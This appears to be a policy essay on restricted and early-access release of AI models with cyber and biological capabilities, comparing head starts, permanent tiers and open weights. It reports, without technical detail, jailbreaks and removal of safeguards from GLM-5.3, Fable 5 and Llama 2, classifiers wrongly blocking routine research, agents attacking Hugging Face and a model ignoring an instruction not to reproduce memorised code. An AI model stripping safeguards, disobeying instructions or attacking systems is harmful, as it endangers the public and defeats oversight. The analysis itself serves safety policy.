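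CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic said it could not assert that the scientists in the five cases intended harm. Some may have been honest researchers who hid their work because they expected a refusal. Identity checks would have helped against users who lied about their location. But a working scientist, like a dishonest employee of an approved security firm, has the qualifications and job that an institutional check requires.

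The scientists' complaint is strongest when a block covers routine work. If Fable 5 refuses to help with a cancer drug, the scientist can use a weaker model and may lose some time. This harm is small compared with an epidemic, but it affects many people every day, and some of the delayed work could save lives. The possible size of an epidemic justifies strict limits on a few areas of biology even if misuse is unlikely, but not blocking questions about blood tests. Anthropic accepted this when it narrowed the classifier.

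As with Glasswing, a lack of problems among existing members would be weak grounds for admitting many more. If 300 organisations used a model for a year with no detected misuse, the true rate could still be about 1% per organisation per year, and monitoring might have missed some cases. That rate might be tolerable if the misuse were spam, but not if it were help with a pandemic virus.

Better evidence would come from testing models on the work that developers want to unblock. Independent biologists could measure how much a current model improves experts' and novices' results on that work compared with existing tools. Other testers could try to extract dangerous help by disguising their requests as permitted research. Developers could also publish how many requests from programme members they still block, how many of those blocks reviewers consider mistaken, and how quickly monitoring detects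 planted cases of misuse.

Such results might justify widening access for one kind of research but not the rest. For example, many more scientists could use the models to design molecules for common drugs, while only a few closely supervised laboratories could still use them for work on viruses with pandemic potential.

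## How early access compares with other ways of releasing a model

A head start helps less in biology than in computer security, so developers may need to release different models in different ways. The table compares six release methods.

| Strategy | Who benefits first | What the developer can learn before wide exposure | Can the developer reverse it? | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate general release with safeguards | Any customer, for whatever the safeguards allow | Only what its staff and outside testers find | Largely, by tightening the safeguards or shutting the model off | An attacker finds a jailbreak before defenders fix their software |
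| Early access, then general release | A few chosen organisations | What the model finds, how fast people repair it, which safeguards obstruct honest work | Largely, before and after general release | Attackers get an equal model during the head start, or a jailbreak after it |
| Permanent access for vetted users only | Users who pass the checks | How vetted users behave over a long period | Yes, one account at a time | Honest defenders stay locked out after attackers find a substitute |
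| Internal use only | The developer, and anyone it sends findings to | What the model does in its own staff's hands | Yes, unless someone steals the weights or the model causes damage itself | The developer finds more flaws than it can report |
| Withholding altogether | Nobody | Only the results of tests before the decision | Yes, by releasing the model later | A rival releases an equal model and defenders are unprepared |
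| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware to run the model | Only what testers find before publication | No | Someone removes the safeguards and shares the altered copy |

### Immediate release

Early access makes most defenders wait. When Glasswing grew to about 200 organisations in June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The programme therefore reached at most one in a thousand of them, and the rest couldn't run the model on their own code.

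Immediate release might not have helped defenders much either. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone on 7 April with the safeguards that Fable 5 had in June, programmers and accountants would have had a better model nine weeks sooner. But the classifiers would have stopped a water company from searching its own code for flaws. Looser safeguards would have helped both the water company and attackers. Early access is therefore most useful while a developer can't reliably tell defensive requests from attacks. As classifiers become more precise, developers have less reason to make defenders wait.

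In spring 2026, OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 with safeguards to ordinary customers, while Anthropic limited Mythos Preview, a model of about equal skill, to its partners. On one set of AISI's cyber tasks, Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher, within the margin of error, according to The Decoder. The older GPT-5.4 scored 52.4%. Once GPT-5.5 was on sale, Glasswing's head start depended partly on OpenAI's safeguards, because a thorough jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would have given an attacker skill similar to that of Mythos Preview.

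This comparison shows that one developer's restriction protects people only as well as its closest rival's safeguards. It doesn't show which company was right, because OpenAI may have missed some misuse of GPT-5.5 and nobody knows what attackers would have done with Mythos Preview.

### Permanent restriction, internal use and withholding

A developer that plans to open a model to the public has to rely on safeguards that may fail. Researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards within days. Permanently limiting access to vetted users avoids this risk, as long as the developer doesn't also sell a public version of the same underlying model.

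*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes permanent access tiers for all AI systems. Anyone could use or download models meant for learning, even anonymously. Models for research and development would require more identity checks the more capable they were. Only vetted organisations could use the most powerful models, and the provider would log what they did. A model's tier would be the strictest of the results on four criteria: its capability, how independently it acts, how much harm is possible in its field, and its intended use and safety record.

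Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to set the tiers. This would answer the complaint that AI companies decide who may defend themselves. But national tiers do little if a developer in another country publishes an equally capable model. Toh and Jain therefore also propose an international standards body, which would need the cooperation of countries that compete in AI.

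In the game designed by Landolt and colleagues, the laboratory could choose a head start of 48 weeks, the length of the whole game, which amounts to permanent restriction. At the standard delay cost it preferred a shorter one, because extra weeks protect hardly anyone once users have installed the patches. However, the game has a fixed set of at most three flaws, while programmers keep introducing new ones in real software, so the case for a long restriction is somewhat stronger in reality than in the game.

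Withholding the model does worse in the game than giving the defender a head start. If neither side gets the new model, the defender gains no advantage, and the laboratory loses 2.4 points for 48 weeks of delay. With a 24-week head start, the laboratory loses 1.2 points and the defender's score improves by 3.48 compared with immediate release. The game covers only software, though, and withholding makes more sense for an ability such as making a pandemic virus.

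Internal use is a compromise in which the developer uses the model to search other people's public code and sends them reports, as OpenAI did with the Linux kernel in October. The developer doesn't have to vet anyone, but it can't scan a bank's private systems, and every report has to pass through its own staff. The people who write the repairs also can't use the model. This is a serious disadvantage because, in the game, how quickly the defender wrote and tested patches affected the outcome more than any other skill.

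### The case for open weights

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists the practical benefits of running an open-weight model on your own machines: no data goes back to the developer, you can adapt the model to your work, you pay only for computing, and nobody can change or withdraw it. The last benefit became clear in June 2026, when a US government order cut foreign customers off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A power company in Seoul with an open-weight model on its own servers could have kept using it.

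Open weights also let people use a model without the developer's approval. An independent researcher whom OpenAI refuses without explanation can download an open-weight model instead. If defenders control the whole system, a provider's classifier can't block them as suspected attackers. Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents attacked in July, defended itself with the open-weight GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

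Open weights let researchers examine a model's parameters directly, alter them to test an explanation, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, which hosted access rarely allows. AISI's Model Transparency team needs access to weights for some of its work. Early-access partners study whichever version the developer gives them and may lose access if they displease the developer. Even Toh and Jain, who oppose publishing the weights of the most powerful models, accept that open weights support independent audits and help people whose languages the large companies neglect.

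Another argument for open-weight models is that they can cost less to use. A full run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. V4-Pro got less far in the attack, but a volunteer or an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

The boldest argument is that the danger was exaggerated. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. His evidence was that he saw little public sign of unusual harm more than a month after the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which he considered as capable as Mythos. He expected more attacks, but no sudden collapse.

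Lambert became less confident in late October, after a rush of critical flaw disclosures that some people called "Black October". He still largely stands by his argument, but says he is nervous about it and thinks "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive, turbulent period of repairs. The disclosures don't settle the question, because a successful defence would also uncover many serious flaws, and the disclosures don't show which models people used to find them. A quiet month after the release was also weak evidence of safety, since attackers may need longer to prepare and victims may not notice an attack immediately.

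Lambert also points out that an exploit is only one part of an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could copy files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. A criminal would still have to attract visitors and make use of the files. Lambert is right that this limits the harm one exploit does, but criminals already know how to lure people to websites.

### What open weights give up

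GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed them in 64% to 100% of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer. However, the security firm Irregular also found that the model refused none of the offensive tasks Irregular set, according to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* in The Straits Times.

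Stronger safeguards might not have lasted. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic's staff weakened GLM-5.3's refusals by editing the model, which could still do most of its normal work. Safety tests on the original model therefore reveal little about the copies that other people alter and share. Anthropic could train a new classifier for Fable 5 after the June bypass, but Z.ai can't force an update to copies of GLM-5.3 on other people's computers.

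The benefits of local use are also limited. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 320 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, far more than an ordinary computer's memory. M4, which the Chinese company MiniMax announced in December, has 2.74 trillion parameters, according to Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances*. A small clinic would have to rent machines to run such a model and trust their owners, though it could choose among several providers.

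A developer can combine early access with open weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced on 14 August that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Selected security partners would test it first. Z.ai called this a "staged approach to release", according to TraeAI. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the standing registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable cyber models.

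Two weeks is very short. With the figures used earlier, defenders who need 60 days and face attackers who need 5 would still be exposed for 41 days. Z.ai also wanted the time to strengthen safeguards, but people could remove those once they had the weights. A much longer wait would have made more sense, because flaws found and fixed before publication stay fixed afterwards.

The case for open weights is strongest when an equally capable model is already available to download. Releasing a second one then helps attackers little, and it gives users more choice and researchers another model to study. The case is weakest for the first model with a new offensive capability, because publishing its weights ends defenders' head start everywhere and cannot be undone.

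### How long restriction can matter

A restriction stops denying a capability to attackers once they can download an equal. Several groups have estimated how long that takes.

| Estimate | Gap between closed and open models | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | About 4 months | An index of general ability |
| AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Cyber tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| US government, September 2026 | About 4 months | Cyber tests of GLM-5.3 |
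| Sebastian Raschka, to December 2026 | Mostly 2 to 6 months | General test scores |

AISI estimates the gap between open and closed models by finding the closed model that performs most like a given open one and comparing their release dates. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier in February. In the longer network attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. The same method gave a gap of 6 to 10 months in 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in cyber skill, but its overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

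General scores can also understate how far open models trail closed ones. For each open model, Raschka, an AI engineer, counts the days between the public release of the first closed model with an equal score and the release of the open model's weights. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that this put Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, only 95 days behind. But on ExploitBench, which tests writing exploits for known browser flaws, CAISI gave Kimi K3 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. Raschka's method also leaves out the weeks a closed model spent in an early-access programme, which are part of a defender's head start.

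Mythos Preview is the best test of these estimates. Epoch AI judged it to be about seven months ahead of the trend on its cyber index. Z.ai was due to publish GLM-5.3's weights around 28 August, 143 days after the Glasswing announcement, or just under five months. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (These are counts of complete exploits, while CAISI's percentages also give credit for partial progress.)

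GLM-5.3 may not equal Mythos Preview in every respect. In Irregular's tests, it completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). In a separate test, it reproduced code from memory after being told not to, so memory may also have improved its results on ExploitBench's known flaws. But memory alone can't explain all its results, because Anthropic's researchers used it to find new flaws in a browser component and combine them into an attack that read files from a visitor's computer.

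If the open model GLM-5.3 roughly equals Mythos in cyber skill, restricting access to that level of skill could keep it from attackers for about five months. Anthropic released Fable 5 after 63 days, so for up to 80 days before GLM-5.3 arrived, a failure of Fable 5's safeguards could also have given attackers that skill. The 24-week window that the laboratory preferred in the two-flaw version of the game would have lasted until 22 September, more than three weeks after GLM-5.3 arrived.

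A reasonable guess is that others will take four to seven months to match the next large advance in cyber skill. A state that steals the weights could do it much sooner, and open developers could take longer if they lack computing power or decide to hold models back. Five months was too short for many repairs, since most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known patch in early November.

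Defenders don't lose their whole advantage when an old model's restriction stops working, because they may already have a better model. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 of Irregular's scenarios, though these were not identical to the 13 that GLM-5.3 attempted. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models months behind American ones. A steady gap gives defenders a new head start with each generation, but each capability still becomes downloadable a few months later.

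### Anthropic's forecast

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic predicted that "many other AI companies" would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. It warned that these companies could release the models without safeguards against misuse.

The first models with similar capabilities came sooner than forecast. GPT-5.5 had already matched Mythos Preview in AISI's tests that spring. GLM-5.3, whose safeguards barely worked, followed less than three months after the forecast. By late September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that such models "have now arrived".

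It is less clear whether "many" companies had them by December. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls it the largest open model in the world. In Raschka's ranking of 3 December it scored 337, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best public closed model. MiniMax said it would publish M4's weights too. Both are strong general models, but Kimi K3 showed that a high general score doesn't guarantee skill at writing exploits. The forecast expected the first rivals later than they arrived, but it may still prove right about the rest. The first rival matters more to a developer planning a head start, because attackers need only one capable model.

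### The cases compared

The programmes differed in how they chose users, how long the head start lasted and what the developer required before the next step.

| Programme | Who chose the users | Head start before public release | Main evidence published | Condition for the next step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | About 6 months for research partners | Reader surveys, detector accuracy, signs of misuse | No alarming findings or misuse | Open weights |
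| Glasswing | Anthropic, later with US government influence | 63 days | Counts of flaws and patches, a public ledger | "Highly robust" safeguards | Fable 5 public, Mythos restricted |
| GPT-5.6 Sol preview | OpenAI, reportedly with officials' approval | 13 days | Tests of the model | Feedback on safeguards, the government's wishes | General release |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 2 weeks | Scores on two cyber tests | The end of the testing period | Open weights |
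| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI | Almost none | Safety tests, counts of flaws | Stronger security and safeguards | Astra public, GPT-6 Cyber restricted |
| Daybreak | OpenAI, by identity and business checks | No end date | Refusal rates, number of members | None for full public access | Permanent tiers |
| Fairwind | Google, by importance | No end date | Flaws found in tests | None for full public access | Permanent tier so far |
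| Biology programmes | OpenAI and Anthropic, mainly through institutions | No end date | Test scores, some laboratory results | Better classifiers, for ordinary biology questions | Permanent tiers so far |

GPT-2, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol eventually reached the public, GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards. Glasswing and Astra each led to the public release of a strong general model with restricted cyber skills. Vetted users kept access to the full cyber skills, so early access to the dangerous capability became permanent. Daybreak, Fairwind and the biology programmes were standing arrangements from the start or soon became so.

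None of the announced conditions depended on how many flaws people had fixed. Anthropic waited for safeguards, OpenAI agreed to limit Sol's preview at the government's request, and Z.ai set a period in advance. Z.ai's condition was the easiest for outsiders to check, but a fixed date doesn't change with the amount of work defenders have left. Anthropic could have responded to bad news under its condition, but the condition had no threshold.

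The published evidence also varied with the kind of programme. Glasswing produced the best record of repairs because it lasted long enough for maintainers to write some patches and because Anthropic tracked individual flaws. A preview of 13 or 14 days can reveal a broken safeguard, but it ends before most repairs reach users. If the companies publish how often they find misuse, the permanent tiers could eventually provide the best evidence about it, since they have the most users and no deadline.
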